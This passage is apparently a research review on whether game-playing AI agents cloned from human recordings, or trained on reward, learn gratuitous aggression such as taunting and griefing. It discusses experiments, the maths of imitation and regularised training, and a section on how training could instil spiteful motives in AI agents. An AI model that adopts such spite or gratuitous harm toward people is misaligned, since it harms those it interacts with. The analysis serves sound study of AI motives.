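# Gratuitous aggression in AI agents trained to imitate human players

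## What counts as gratuitous aggression, and how game agents learn

Gratuitous aggression in a game is harm to another player that does not help the aggressor reach the game's goal. People often harm others this way, for example by blocking teammates in doorways, mocking players they have just beaten, or sometimes deliberately losing a match to get back at someone who annoyed them. Some computer-controlled players, or agents, learn from recordings of people playing, and these agents might learn the aggression along with the skill. Other agents learn only from a score, without any recordings of human play.

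A driver in an online race is running sixth, with one slower car behind. On an empty straight, the driver brakes hard and the car behind runs into the back. Both lose time and neither gains a place. If an AI driver did the same, it might have learned from people who drive like that, misread the track, or been trained without a penalty for braking there. The crash may also have helped it in a way that a spectator would miss, for instance by knocking out a rival for the season's title. The question also matters commercially, since the Forza racing games used opponents that learned from their customers' driving.

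### Terms, and where they blur

Instrumental aggression is harm that helps the agent reach its goal, such as shooting an enemy in a shooting game or forcing a rival wide to take a corner in a race. Most violence in games is instrumental. In a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, any harm that improves the attacker's chances is instrumental, so harm is gratuitous only if it comes after the result is settled or doesn't affect it.

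Griefing means deliberately spoiling the game for other players. Taunting means using words or gestures to humiliate an opponent, and the best-known gesture is "teabagging", crouching repeatedly over a beaten rival. Spite is the motive of someone who values another's loss for its own sake, even when they lose something themselves. An agent can also do gratuitous harm through carelessness, and observers can seldom tell from a single crash whether the agent was careless or spiteful.

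A player's goal has to be defined independently of the player's intentions, as the result the game scores or, for an agent trained on reward, the result its training rewarded. Otherwise, a griefer could argue that spoiling the match is the goal, which would make the harm instrumental.

Real conduct is still hard to fit into these categories. Ruotsalainen and Meriläinen (2023), in *Young Video Game Players’ Self-Identified Toxic Gaming Behaviour*, interviewed twelve players aged 16 to 27 at a gaming festival in Helsinki, all of whom admitted to behaving badly in games. One of them, Airi, described men on the voice channel shouting to break her concentration when the whole round depends on a single player. The same words may win the men the round if they are opponents, but can only hurt them if they are her teammates. Another interviewee, Ariel, routinely answers abuse with abuse, which is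 also hard to classify because retaliation can deter someone the player will meet again, but not a stranger who is gone in ten minutes.

### Taking the payoff away

A working test is to remove the benefit of an aggressive act and see whether the act persists. If a driver rams rivals to gain places, researchers can change the rules so that ramming never gains a place. They can also add a small penalty, say two seconds per collision. Instrumental harm ought to fade once it brings no benefit, while spite ought to persist despite a small penalty, though perhaps less often.

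One of the Helsinki interviews describes something close to a natural version of the test. Ira quit a casual match halfway through, furious with teammates who would not play their roles. "If I get a penalty for this then so be it," she recalled thinking. Leaving hurt the team, gained her nothing in the match and exposed her to a sanction. Anger probably explains this better than malice does, but quitting still meets the test for gratuitous harm.

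Researchers can be misled if they change the scoring only after training has ended. A trained agent acts on what it learned in training, not on the current scoring rules, so even a purely instrumental habit will continue when it no longer earns a reward. Researchers have to change the payoff and then retrain the agent. Changing the payoff has no effect on an agent that only copied people, because its training used no payoff. For that kind of agent, the useful experiment is to delete the human examples of the act from the recordings, retrain, and check whether the act still appears.

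### How the agents learn

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way for an agent to learn from human players. A program records what was on the screen at each moment and which keys the player pressed. A neural network trains on these pairs to estimate, from the screen image alone, how likely a human would be to press each key. During play, the agent chooses its key presses according to these estimates. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, tested this method on twelve games, from Atari classics to modern titles. Their agents were weak by present standards (under 5% of the human score in *Ms. Pac-Man*), but the basic method has not changed. The network is trained only to predict what the person did, whether that was clever, idle or nasty, and the game score plays no part in the training.

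How an agent chooses actions from its estimates matters a lot for aggression, and two agents with the same network and the same recordings can differ in how rude they are. Kanervisto and colleagues got better play when the agent drew its actions at random in proportion to the estimates than when it always took the most likely action. Suppose people taunt in one out of fifty situations of a certain kind. An agent that always takes the most likely action will never taunt there, while one that draws from accurate estimates will taunt about once in fifty.

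A reward-only agent learns without any human examples, and at first it acts more or less at random. The training program adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they led to good scores and less likely if they led to bad ones. It repeats this for what can amount to thousands of years of game time. Because the adjustments depend only on the score, habits that neither raise nor lower it are under no steady pressure to appear or disappear.

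Self-play can supply opponents for this kind of training. The agent plays against copies of itself, often including older ones, so its opponents improve as it does. In their survey of the field, *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) write that developers who want the strongest possible agent can use self-play without human knowledge, while those who want a believable one do better to train on human games. They also point out that much of what people do in games serves no objective. For example, a *Diablo* player whose character leaves a trail of ice may run around drawing shapes on the ground. They argue that algorithms built to increase playing strength would probably treat such behaviour as noise. The same argument should apply to teabagging, which seems similar to the ice drawings but hostile.

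Many systems mix the methods. Developers may clone human play first and then improve the clone by trial and error. They may also use human-regularised training, in which the agent trains for reward but is penalised for departing from a model of human play. Mixing methods makes it harder to tell where a given habit came from.

### Four explanations for harm that looks pointless

Most people explain gratuitous aggression as copying, and sometimes copying is easy to recognise. Suppose a cloned agent in a shooting game kills an opponent, walks over to the body and crouches up and down on it. Random error is very unlikely to produce that sequence, so the recordings must have contained it. The same behaviour would be hard to explain if an agent trained only on reward did it reliably.

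But a cloned agent can also do harm that no human in the recordings ever did. Kanervisto and colleagues describe a case from *Doom*, in which the plasma gun produces a long blue flash when it fires. The flash appears in many of the recorded frames where the player is holding down the fire button, so the network learns to fire when it sees the flash, even though firing is what causes it. Such an agent may well keep shooting when a teammate is in front of it. Human reaction time causes a similar problem. People press the key a split second after the event they are reacting to, so the recording pairs the key press with a later frame, in which the enemy may already have gone. An onlooker could mistake either error for aggression. Because both errors arise from the copying procedure itself, a finding that cloned agents do more harm than reward-only agents would not yet show that they had learned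 malice.

The third possibility is that the act has no effect on the agent's reward. For example, a racing agent whose reward stops at the finish line might ram the cars slowing down beyond it. Training would have neither encouraged nor discouraged this. The small-penalty version of the test is most useful here. If the agent is retrained with a slight penalty for contact after the line, the ramming should disappear, whereas ramming out of spite would be more likely to persist.

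Finally, the harm may have a use that is not obvious. Świechowski and Ślęzak report a match in the tactical game *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift* in which the AI player had two soldiers left and its opponent had one. One of the AI's soldiers had a line of fire to the enemy, but the other stood in the way. The AI fired anyway, killed both its own soldier and the enemy, and won. People rarely do this, since they tend to avoid harming their own side. The program chose its moves by scoring options and searching ahead. It had never learned from human players or formed any attitude to its soldiers. The shot looks callous but was entirely instrumental, since a match ends when one side has no units left and this was a quick way to end it.

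The braking driver could belong under any of these headings, and a few ordinary checks would help tell which. Researchers could search the training laps for people braking in front of rivals, to see whether the agent might have copied them. They could also check whether the agent brakes on that straight when the track is empty, which would point to an error. Retraining with a collision penalty would show whether the habit persisted because it carried little penalty, and the season's standings might show whether it improved the agent's results. The explanations can also combine. An agent that copies a taunt and then trains for reward may keep the taunt because taunting never lost it a point.

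### How often people do it

An agent can copy aggression only if it appears in human play, and surveys show that harassment is common in online games. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, has run a yearly survey of online games. For *Hate is No Game* (2023), it asked 1,971 American players aged 10 to 45 in August 2023 about the previous six months. Among adults, 76% had experienced harassment, down from 86% a year earlier, as had 75% of those aged 10 to 17, up from 67%. In Take This' *Perceptions of Harm in Online Gaming* (2024), as many as eight in ten players reported having been a victim of some form of toxic behaviour.

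These percentages cover a wide range of behavior. ADL counts name-calling and griefing as harassment, as well as more serious acts, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Survey finds growing harassment among US gamers*, a report on an earlier round of the same survey. Recordings of actual play gave somewhat different results. For ADL's *Hate and Harassment Present in Almost Half of Online Multiplayer Gaming Sessions* (2025), students and other young adults recorded nearly 250 hours of four popular shooting games and met harassment in almost half of their sessions. They played under usernames such as "Proud2bJewish" and "Proud2bMexican", so the rate for an ordinary username could well be lower.

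More important for imitation, all these figures count victims, and a few offenders can reach many victims. If one player in a hundred misbehaves in any given match, and you play each match with nine strangers, you would meet an offender in about 9% of matches. Over fifty matches, you would have a 99% chance of meeting at least one. A victim rate of 76% is therefore compatible with a small minority of offenders. *Identifying toxic behaviour in online games*, Schrottenbacher's student thesis on the shooter *Team Fortress 2*, describes the research on gaming communities as pointing to such a minority. An agent cloned from recordings learns from the share of recorded moments that contain the act, and that share may be tiny. Much of the abuse would also be missing from the data, since harassment happens mainly in voice chat, according to ADL, and an agent trained on screen images and key presses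 has no voice to copy.

Surveys also cannot separate spite from rage or tactics. Economists have tried to do so in the laboratory with joy-of-destruction games, which in effect apply the payoff-removal test to people. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, every student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, which cost the student nothing and brought no gain. In the open version, the partner could see exactly what had happened, and students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In the hidden version, chance also destroyed some money, so the partner usually could not tell who was to blame, and the rate was 39.4%. In both versions, destruction jumped in the last round, when the victim could no longer retaliate.

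Forty students is a small sample, and destruction that costs nothing is a weak test of spite. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had pairs of strangers play a game in which they met only once and each could pay to destroy some of the other's money. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of these experiments, reports that players paid one unit for every five they destroyed. About 26% of participants paid when chance might have destroyed the money anyway, and 10% did when their choice was plain to see.

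Other studies also find that people still destroy others' money when they have to pay to do it. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pooled 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed others' money without financial gain in about 30% of the decisions where they could. The rate was 34% where destruction was free and 28% where it cost something. This difference is not statistically significant across all the games after controlling for other factors, but a cost does make destruction less frequent within joy-of-destruction games and closely related ones. The type of game mattered more than the cost, with the rate reaching 60% in "vendetta" games, where two players take turns stealing from each other at a cost.

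In many of these games attacking also offers protection, so not all of this should be read as pure malice. Of the people who destroyed in Abbink and Herrmann's hidden version, 56.3% expected the other player to do the same to them. Jeon and Mago collect experiments that remove this fear by letting only one side attack, with mixed results. In a 2014 game by Abbink and de Haan, where a player could pay to disable the other for good, nobody did so when only one side had the power to, while 77.8% did when both had it. Simunovic and colleagues found that the share of participants who attacked fell from about half to 4% when only one side could attack. But Kessler and colleagues still found 15.5% destroying with nothing to fear, and Chowdhury and colleagues found 11%. Price may explain part of the disagreement, since striking cost money in Abbink and de Haan's game and was free in Chowdhury's.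 On these numbers, between none and about one in six people will harm a stranger when they have nothing to gain or fear, and fear explains much of the far higher rates in the two-sided games.

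## What theory predicts for imitation and for reward

If the players in a set of recordings taunt in 3% of the situations where they could, a perfect clone of them will also taunt in 3%, because cloning maximises the probability of the recorded actions. Reward training maximises expected reward, which includes no term for human habits, so how often the agent taunts depends on how much reward it loses by taunting.

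### Why a perfect clone taunts at the human rate

Write s for a situation in the game, a for the action the human took in it, and π(a | s) for the probability the network gives that action. Over N recorded moments, cloning adjusts the network to make this sum as large as possible:

log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_N | s_N)

The imitation loss has no term for the score, the player's reason for acting, or the effect on anyone else. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, trained an agent by behavioural cloning on 95 hours of strangers' matches in a popular shooting game.

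If people taunt with probability p in one kind of situation, and the clone taunts there with probability q, the average contribution to the sum is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). This average peaks at q = p, where its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero, so a clone that is politer than the people it imitates scores as less accurate. When p is 3%, the average is −0.135 for a clone that also taunts 3% of the time, −0.208 for one that taunts 0.1% of the time, and −0.693 for one that taunts half the time.

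Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) show in *Transcendence* that if recordings come from many people, and each player is equally likely to have supplied any given example, the best possible predictor assigns each action the average of the players' own probabilities.

Real clones fall short of this ideal. Pearce and Zhu gave their agent only the controls it needed for a reasonable level of play, and a clone without a crouch key cannot teabag, even if the players in the recordings do. They also had the network predict each key independently, so the clone may fail to reproduce gestures that need several keys at once. Small errors also add up and can carry a clone into situations the recordings barely cover. There it has to extrapolate, and we can no longer predict much about its behavior from the human rate.

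### How the choice of action changes the rate

An agent that always takes the most likely action will drop a taunt that people use 3% of the time, but it will overuse one that is common in a particular situation. Suppose that just after a kill, people crouch over the body 30% of the time and divide the other 70% evenly among ten other actions. Crouching is then the most likely action, so the agent will crouch after every kill, over three times as often as people do. Whether the agent uses a taunt therefore depends more on how concentrated the taunt is in particular situations than on how often people use it overall.

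Developers can also choose something in between by setting a temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the agent follows the human rates, and as T approaches zero it always takes the most likely action. With only two options and T = 0.5, a taunt with a 3% probability falls to 0.1%, and one with a 60% probability rises to 69%. Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature works like a majority vote among the people in the data. They trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and at a temperature near zero it played at around 1500 because it avoided blunders that only a few players made. A low temperature should also remove taunts that only a minority of players use, but not those that most players use.

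Few developers use the same rule to choose every kind of action. Pearce and Zhu's agent took the most likely option for movement, because random sampling made it jerk about, but sampled at random for reloading, jumping and firing. The network seldom gave any of those three a probability above one half, so an agent that always took the more likely option would rarely have done any of them.

Some training choices produce acts that nobody in the recordings performed. Pearce and Zhu first trained the mouse movements by squared error, which penalises the distance between the predicted movement and the real one, and the agent aimed halfway between two possible paths. In a race, if half the recorded drivers pass a slow car on the left and half on the right, a clone trained this way could drive into the back of it, which the other driver would probably call ramming. *Imitating Human Behaviour with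 Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem with a network that builds each action by gradually removing noise and can keep distinct options separate. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on cloning drivers, lists other methods that can do this.

Pearce and colleagues tried a setting called guidance, borrowed from image generators, which favours actions specific to the situation. It made the agent choose less common actions more often and play worse. Crouching over a body to taunt is highly specific to its situation, so guidance could plausibly make a clone taunt more often than humans do.

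### Whose habits the recordings contain

An average taunt rate of 3% could arise because every player taunts after 3% of their kills, or because 3% of players taunt after every kill and the rest never do. A clone that sees only the current screen would taunt after about 3% of its kills in both cases. Over a match with twenty kills, it has a 46% chance of taunting at least once, whereas in the second group of humans only 3% of players would taunt at all, but each of them would do it twenty times.

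Memory can undo this. If the clone's input includes its own earlier behaviour, its first taunt is strong evidence that it is copying one of the three, and the best prediction is that the taunting will continue. The strength of this effect depends on how much history the network uses. Pearce and Zhu's agent had a memory, but they trained it on six-second stretches and cleared the memory between them. Six seconds is long enough to link a taunt to the kill before it, but probably too short to learn lasting hostility toward a particular player.

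In chess, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) write in *Mixture of Masters* that models trained on thousands of players' games tend towards "mode-averaged behavior", with blurred styles and few rare strategies. Some of this loss may come from how such models choose their moves, since Frisoni and colleagues' own tests always took the most likely one. To preserve individual styles, they trained a separate copy of the network for each of ten grandmasters, counting only that player's moves in the training objective. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that another system, Maia4All, can adapt to a new player from as few as 20 games. These methods aren't specific to good players, so a network tuned on a habitual griefer's matches should also learn to grief.

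Developers also change the mix of play an agent learns from when they choose which games to keep. Kanervisto and colleagues found that training on only the best 5% of games raised their agent's score in the arcade game *Q\*bert* from barely better than random to over 20% of the human score. Pearce and Zhu's recording program followed whichever player was doing best, and they discarded periods when the player stood still. They then trained their agent further on about three hours of play by one strong player.

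These filters could increase or decrease aggression. Keeping only top scorers would exclude most people who lose on purpose, and removing motionless periods would exclude someone who sabotages a team by standing idle. But the top scorer in a shooting match also has the most kills, and so the most chances to taunt.

### What reward training removes and what it leaves alone

An agent trained only on reward maximises its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. Training can make an act more or less likely only through the act's effect on that total, or as a side effect of learning something else.

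Suppose a taunt lowers the expected total reward by c compared with doing something useful. In the simplest version of trial-and-error training, where the agent has two options and taunts with probability p, each update pushes against taunting with a strength of c × p × (1 − p). If c is positive, every update discourages taunting, so with enough training the taunt disappears. The strength depends on p because the agent has to taunt before training can register the lost reward. At 3% the push is less than an eighth as strong as at 50%, so a habit that lowers reward only slightly and is already rare can last a long time, and an agent whose training stopped early may still have it.

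If c is zero, the push is also zero, and the rate depends on where the network started, on noise, and on changes that spill over from similar situations. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how unstable such choices can be. In two standard reward-trained agents playing Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in roughly 6% to 9% of situations on average. Late in training, when the score had stopped improving, each update still changed it in about 5% of situations.

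This only partly supports the idea that chance decides between actions that don't affect reward. Schaul and colleagues found that most of the changes were not swaps between actions with the same outcome. But a training method that widened the estimated differences in value between actions made the changes much less frequent, as one would expect if near-ties are easily reversed.

Random actions are also more likely to produce some kinds of harm than others. Bumping into a teammate takes one wrong step, while teabagging takes a sequence of key presses. An agent that chooses at random among ten actions has a one in a hundred million chance of producing a given sequence of eight. Taunting during a match also usually puts the player at a disadvantage, because it takes time and leaves them exposed. The theory therefore predicts that agents trained only on reward will cause clumsy or idle harm,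 mostly when the score is already settled, and will produce hardly any recognisable taunts.

### When another player's loss raises the reward

That prediction assumes the reward depends only on the agent's own results, and in many games it doesn't. In a two-player zero-sum game, any loss to the opponent is a gain to the agent. With more players, the scoring rule determines which players' losses raise the agent's reward. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, seven powers fight over 34 supply centres. A common rule for drawn games squares each player's number of centres and divides by the sum of everyone's squares. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule for its agents.

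Suppose four powers survive, with 12, 11, 10 and 1 centres. The player with 10 scores 100/366, or 27%. If the player with 11 loses five centres to the smallest power, the player with 10 still has 10 centres but scores 100/316, or 32%. If the leader had taken those five centres instead, the score would have fallen to 23%. An agent trained on this rule therefore has a reason to help break up a strong rival even when it takes none of the rival's centres, which may look like malice to the victim.

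Ranking can even reward harm that lowers the aggressor's own payoff. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model that Morgan and Steiglitz used to study when evolution would favour spite. In the standard model, strategies spread according to their own payoff, and spite dies out. In Morgan and Steiglitz's model, they spread according to their own payoff minus β times the other player's, where β runs from 0 to 1 and measures the degree of spite. An act that lowers the aggressor's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 3 then has a value of −1 + 3β, which is positive when β is above one third. If selection depends only on who did better in each pair, β is 1 and the act's value is +2.

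The effect should weaken as the number of rivals grows. Harming one rival by 3 lowers the average of two rivals by 1.5, which is more than the 1 that the attacker loses, but it lowers the average of thirty by only 0.1. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) modeled a bargaining game and found that, under strong selection, spite was less common in a population of 100 than in populations of 10 or 20, which fits this prediction. By this argument, developers who keep whichever agents win head-to-head matches are more likely to end up with harmful ones than developers who compare absolute scores across a large pool.

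Harm of this kind is instrumental during training because it raises the quantity that training selects for. It can become gratuitous if the agent continues it out of habit in a game where ranking no longer matters.

### Training for reward while staying close to human play

Human-regularised training combines the two objectives. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, start from a clone of human play and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. Let h(a) be the clone's probability for an action in the current situation, Q(a) the expected reward from taking it, and π(a) the probability the agent will use. The agent maximises

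Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / h(a)]

where each sum runs over the available actions. The first part is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, multiplied by a weight λ that the developers choose.

The solution takes only a couple of steps. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no improvement. That requires Q(a) − λ log[π(a) / h(a)] to equal the same number K for every action. Solving for π(a) gives h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) × exp(−K/λ), and the last factor is the same for all actions, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. Hence

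π(a) is proportional to h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The agent multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's expected reward. Bakhtin and colleagues use a version of this formula in their Diplomacy agents, with a second temperature that shrinks towards zero as the calculation proceeds.

If people use a taunt 3% of the time and every action has the same expected reward, the taunt's factor matches the others' and its rate stays at 3%. If the taunt's expected reward is instead 0.1 lower than the others' and λ = 0.05, its factor relative to theirs is exp(−0.1/0.05) = exp(−2), or about 0.135. Multiplying gives 0.03 × 0.135 = 0.0041, and dividing by the new total of 0.97 + 0.0041 gives a taunt rate of about 0.4%. The table shows the rate for other values.

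| Effect of the taunt on expected reward | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.1 | 3.6% | 18.6% | 99.9% |
| None | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Lowers it by 0.01 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Lowers it by 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.0001% |

A taunt that doesn't affect reward stays at the human rate for any λ above zero, however little weight the developers put on human play. So an agent could become far stronger than the people it learned from and still make such taunts as often as they did. If taunting rattles opponents into mistakes, as in the top row, this kind of training will make it more common than it was among people, though the taunting is then instrumental. An act with a human probability of zero stays at zero, so deleting every example of it from the recordings should work here too, provided that the clone then gives it no probability.

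In practice the agent has only an estimate of Q, and errors in that estimate matter when λ is small. Bakhtin and colleagues' agents played most of the game with λ = 0.0001, on a score that runs from 0 to 1. At that setting, an overestimate of 0.0005 in the value of a taunt that doesn't affect the score would raise the taunt's probability from 3% to 82%, and an equal underestimate would lower it to 0.02%. The probability stays at 3% in the table because the table assumes exact values, so a real agent with a very small λ may behave more like a reward-only one.

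If h gives every action the same probability, human data has no influence and the agent chooses by expected reward alone, with some randomness. Jacob and colleagues note that this matches quantal response equilibrium, an older economic model of imperfect players. If a taunt is one of ten actions with equal expected reward, the agent would choose it 10% of the time. A particular taunt can therefore be more common without human data than with it.

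### Spite as a product of training

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict and suffering that advanced AI might cause, has asked when training would produce an agent that wants to harm others. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, which the group published in 2023, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, in some circumstances, it values thwarting others as an end in itself. The definition covers a general wish to harm, a wish to harm wrongdoers, and a wish to harm members of some group, but not punishment meant purely to deter the person punished.

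They describe four ways that training could produce such a motive. Imitation is the most relevant to agents trained to copy human players. If the people in the recordings often retaliate when it brings them no benefit, an agent that wants to retaliate will predict them well, and training may favour that agent. The motive can also act as a proxy for reward. When the agent with the highest score survives, hurting the others directly helps an agent survive, so training might instil a liking for hurting them.

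Spite can also work as a commitment. An opponent may give way if it believes an agent will fight whatever the consequences, so an agent that enjoys fighting can end up with more than one that fights only when it expects to gain. But Macé and colleagues cite work showing that this advantage disappears when others cannot tell what the agent wants. Anonymous opponents who meet for ten minutes have little chance to learn what an agent wants.

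The last route is a failure to generalise. For example, an agent might learn to threaten retaliation so severe that nobody provokes the agent during training. Because the agent never carries out the threat, training never corrects its severity, and the first real provocation could bring an extreme response.

To prevent this, Macé and colleagues suggest filtering the human data, selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance, and giving agents some reward for benefiting others. They caution that less spiteful agents might be easier to exploit, and they are not confident that developers can reliably shape the motives of a system whose training has otherwise gone wrong. In the essay, they argue from mechanisms, without experiments, and do not estimate how likely any of the four is.

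One commenter on the essay asked how spite could be a commitment device and still count as spite, since harm that serves a strategic purpose is instrumental. It can be both because evolution or training favors vengeful agents for their strategic advantage, while the agents themselves want revenge for its own sake.

Another commenter questioned the focus on spite alone, citing a 2018 study of 1,261 people by Moshagen and colleagues in which spitefulness correlated with psychopathy (0.74) and with sadism and Machiavellianism (0.59 each). The reply was that researchers have studied spite more than other malevolent preferences, and that it is easier to identify training environments that would encourage spite. But correlations between human personality traits may be weak evidence about neural networks, as the commenter acknowledged.

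A commenter also pointed out that human spite evolved among competitors, whereas language models at the time were not trained in competition with other agents. This objection is much weaker for game agents, since self-play makes agents compete during training.

### Whether copying an act copies the motive

Macé and colleagues' imitation route requires the agent to acquire a motive along with the behaviour, but the cloning objective does not require a motive. It fixes only the probabilities of actions in recorded situations, and two very different networks could produce the same probabilities. One might link the sight of a fresh kill to the crouch key and contain nothing else relevant. Another might represent how the beaten player is likely to react and favour whatever humiliates them most. Both would score equally well on the recordings, so training cannot directly distinguish them.

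There is some reason to think that training a program to predict people's actions may lead it to represent their goals. Jacob and colleagues added a search that looks ahead for good results to networks that imitate human chess and Go players. This raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. People play to win, so a program that also searches for winning moves predicts them slightly better. By analogy, a program that represented a griefer's goals might predict griefing slightly better.

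But the researchers added the search from outside, so the result doesn't show that a clone would develop one by itself. The search also improved prediction by only about one percentage point, and gave no clear improvement in Diplomacy. Plain imitation of acts predicts almost as well without it, at least for ordinary moves. Networks also often rely on a surface cue when one is available, as did the *Doom* agents that fired at their own muzzle flash.

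Human revenge may be easier to copy as a rule than as a plan. Macé and colleagues quote a review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), which found that people setting a punishment attend more to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will deter anyone. People also take revenge on partners they will never meet again. An imitation-trained agent that answers each insult with one of similar size would reproduce much of this behaviour without representing deterrence or anger.

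Experiments could distinguish the two possibilities by testing the clone in situations its recordings don't cover. Suppose the game adds a way to humiliate a beaten player that uses keys the clone already presses for other purposes. A clone that has only learned to crouch over bodies will keep crouching, while one with something like the motive might switch to the new method when it works better. Researchers could also show the victim's reaction in some matches and hide it in others. A difference in taunting would be weaker evidence, because people probably taunt more when they can see the reaction, and the clone could have copied that pattern.

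## Experiments with agents cloned from recorded play

Researchers have cloned players of *Counter-Strike*, *Doom*, *Fortnite* and other action games, but none of these studies counted how often the clones taunted, griefed or did other harm for no gain. The closest was an evaluation of *Minecraft* agents in which judges recorded whether each player had harmed a village. Most of the other studies measured skill or how closely a clone's movement and shooting matched a person's.

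### Shooting at chickens, and playing aggressively

Pearce and Zhu noticed that their clone sometimes fired at the chickens that wander around the maps in *Counter-Strike*. In the deathmatch mode they used, players score by killing opponents, so shooting a chicken earns no points and wastes ammunition. They mentioned the habit briefly, as one of the clone's "playful quirks", and did not count how often it happened.

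The clone may have copied people who shoot chickens for fun, or it may have mistaken the chickens for enemies, since its input images were only 280 by 150 pixels. Checking how often people in the recordings shoot chickens would help show which explanation is right, but even a faithful copy of the habit would be weak evidence about griefing, which is directed at other players. A version of the clone with further training reliably distinguished teammates from enemies, and Pearce and Zhu do not describe it attacking teammates.

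The recordings should contain plenty of ordinary rudeness, because the players were strangers to each other and were not playing for a researcher. The researchers made the recordings by joining official public servers as a spectator and saving 16 images a second. A spectator cannot see which keys a player presses, so they wrote rules to work this out from changes in the player's state. If the ammunition count fell, for example, the player must have fired.

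Spick, Bradley and colleagues deliberately cloned an aggressive *Doom* player in *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom* (2024). They recorded ten people over 41 deathmatches, about 541,000 frames, and cut out the start of each match and the time players spent waiting to return after dying. They trained separate clones on three of the best players and classed each clone's style by where it went, how much damage it did and how often it died. The aggressive clone rushed to the centre of the map, where most of the fighting was, and averaged 9.2 kills and 10.9 deaths in test matches against the game's built-in bots. A more cautious clone kept to the edges and averaged 7.8 kills and 7.6 deaths. The players they copied had died 11.1 and 7.9 times per match against human opponents, so the difference in style carried over well.

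All of this aggression is instrumental, since everyone else in a deathmatch is an enemy and players score by killing. It also doesn't depend on human examples. Spick and colleagues trained other agents on reward alone, and those agents headed for the centre as the stronger human players did. They differed from people mainly in how they turned the camera, jerking the view around to aim faster. On a scale where zero means identical, their turning speeds were 0.14 away from people's, compared with 0.02 for the clones.

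### How faithfully clones copy a habit

In *Humanlike Behavior in a Third-Person Shooter with Imitation Learning*, Farhang, Mulcahy and colleagues measured how well a clone copies crouching, the usual way to taunt in a shooter. They recorded five people fighting a scripted bot in a custom *Fortnite* map for eight hours. They then trained one network on four of the players, with a label for each so that it could imitate any of them. Some of the four crouched or jumped a lot and others never did. The network reproduced these differences, but it crouched and jumped less than the people had and did not reproduce one player's crouching at all.

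The training method may explain the missing crouches. Farhang and colleagues trained the network to minimise squared error and applied a cut-off to decide whether it had pressed a key. If a player crouches in 20% of similar moments, the best prediction under squared error is 0.2, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the clone would never crouch then. A taunt that people use only occasionally would disappear in the same way.

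Probably none of this crouching was taunting. The opponent was a bot, and the match restarted as soon as either side died, which left no time to stand over the body. In many shooters, crouching also steadies a player's aim or makes them harder to hit.

Spick and colleagues' method could distort rates in the opposite direction. They selected training examples so that each batch contained about as many moments with a given key pressed as without. This helps a network learn rare actions, but also teaches it that they are common. Unless the developers correct for this, such a clone may attack more often, and so seem more hostile, than the person it copies.

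A clone can also match people closely on one measure and poorly on another. Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, built a two-against-two shooter modelled on *Valorant*, where one team tries to plant a bomb and the other tries to stop it. They recorded 28 people for 48.6 hours and trained six networks of different sizes. They compared bots with people using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. When attacking, their best network scored 0.002 for kills per round, which is nearly identical to people, but 0.545 for average speed, because the bots moved faster. Taunting usually means stopping for a moment, so a close match on kills gives little reason to expect one on taunts.

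These bots had no crouch key, so they could not teabag. Shots per kill was the measure most likely to pick up gratuitous aggression, since it rises when a player keeps firing into a dead opponent, but poor aim raises it too. The researchers had also told some players to "be distracting" so that enemies would look at them instead of their teammate. A bot that copied those players might seem to be showing off when it was repeating a useful tactic.

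A small amount of new data can replace a clone's habits. Pearce and Zhu compared where players spent their time on the map, using a distance that is zero for identical patterns. The clone trained on public matches was 0.45 away from the public players, while the game's own bot was 0.62 away. After further training on about three hours of one expert's play, the clone was 0.94 away from the public players and 0.35 away from the expert. Training on a few hours of polite play might likewise remove a taunt that the clone had learned from the public.

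### Harm to villages in Minecraft

The BASALT competition asked for agents that could carry out *Minecraft* tasks that the game does not score, such as building a house that matches the rest of a village. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released 361 hours of human demonstrations, together with judges' evaluations of the agents entered in 2022. Most demonstrators were contractors earning $20 an hour. For the two tasks set in a village, the organisers told them not to harm the village, for example by taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, or attacking villagers.

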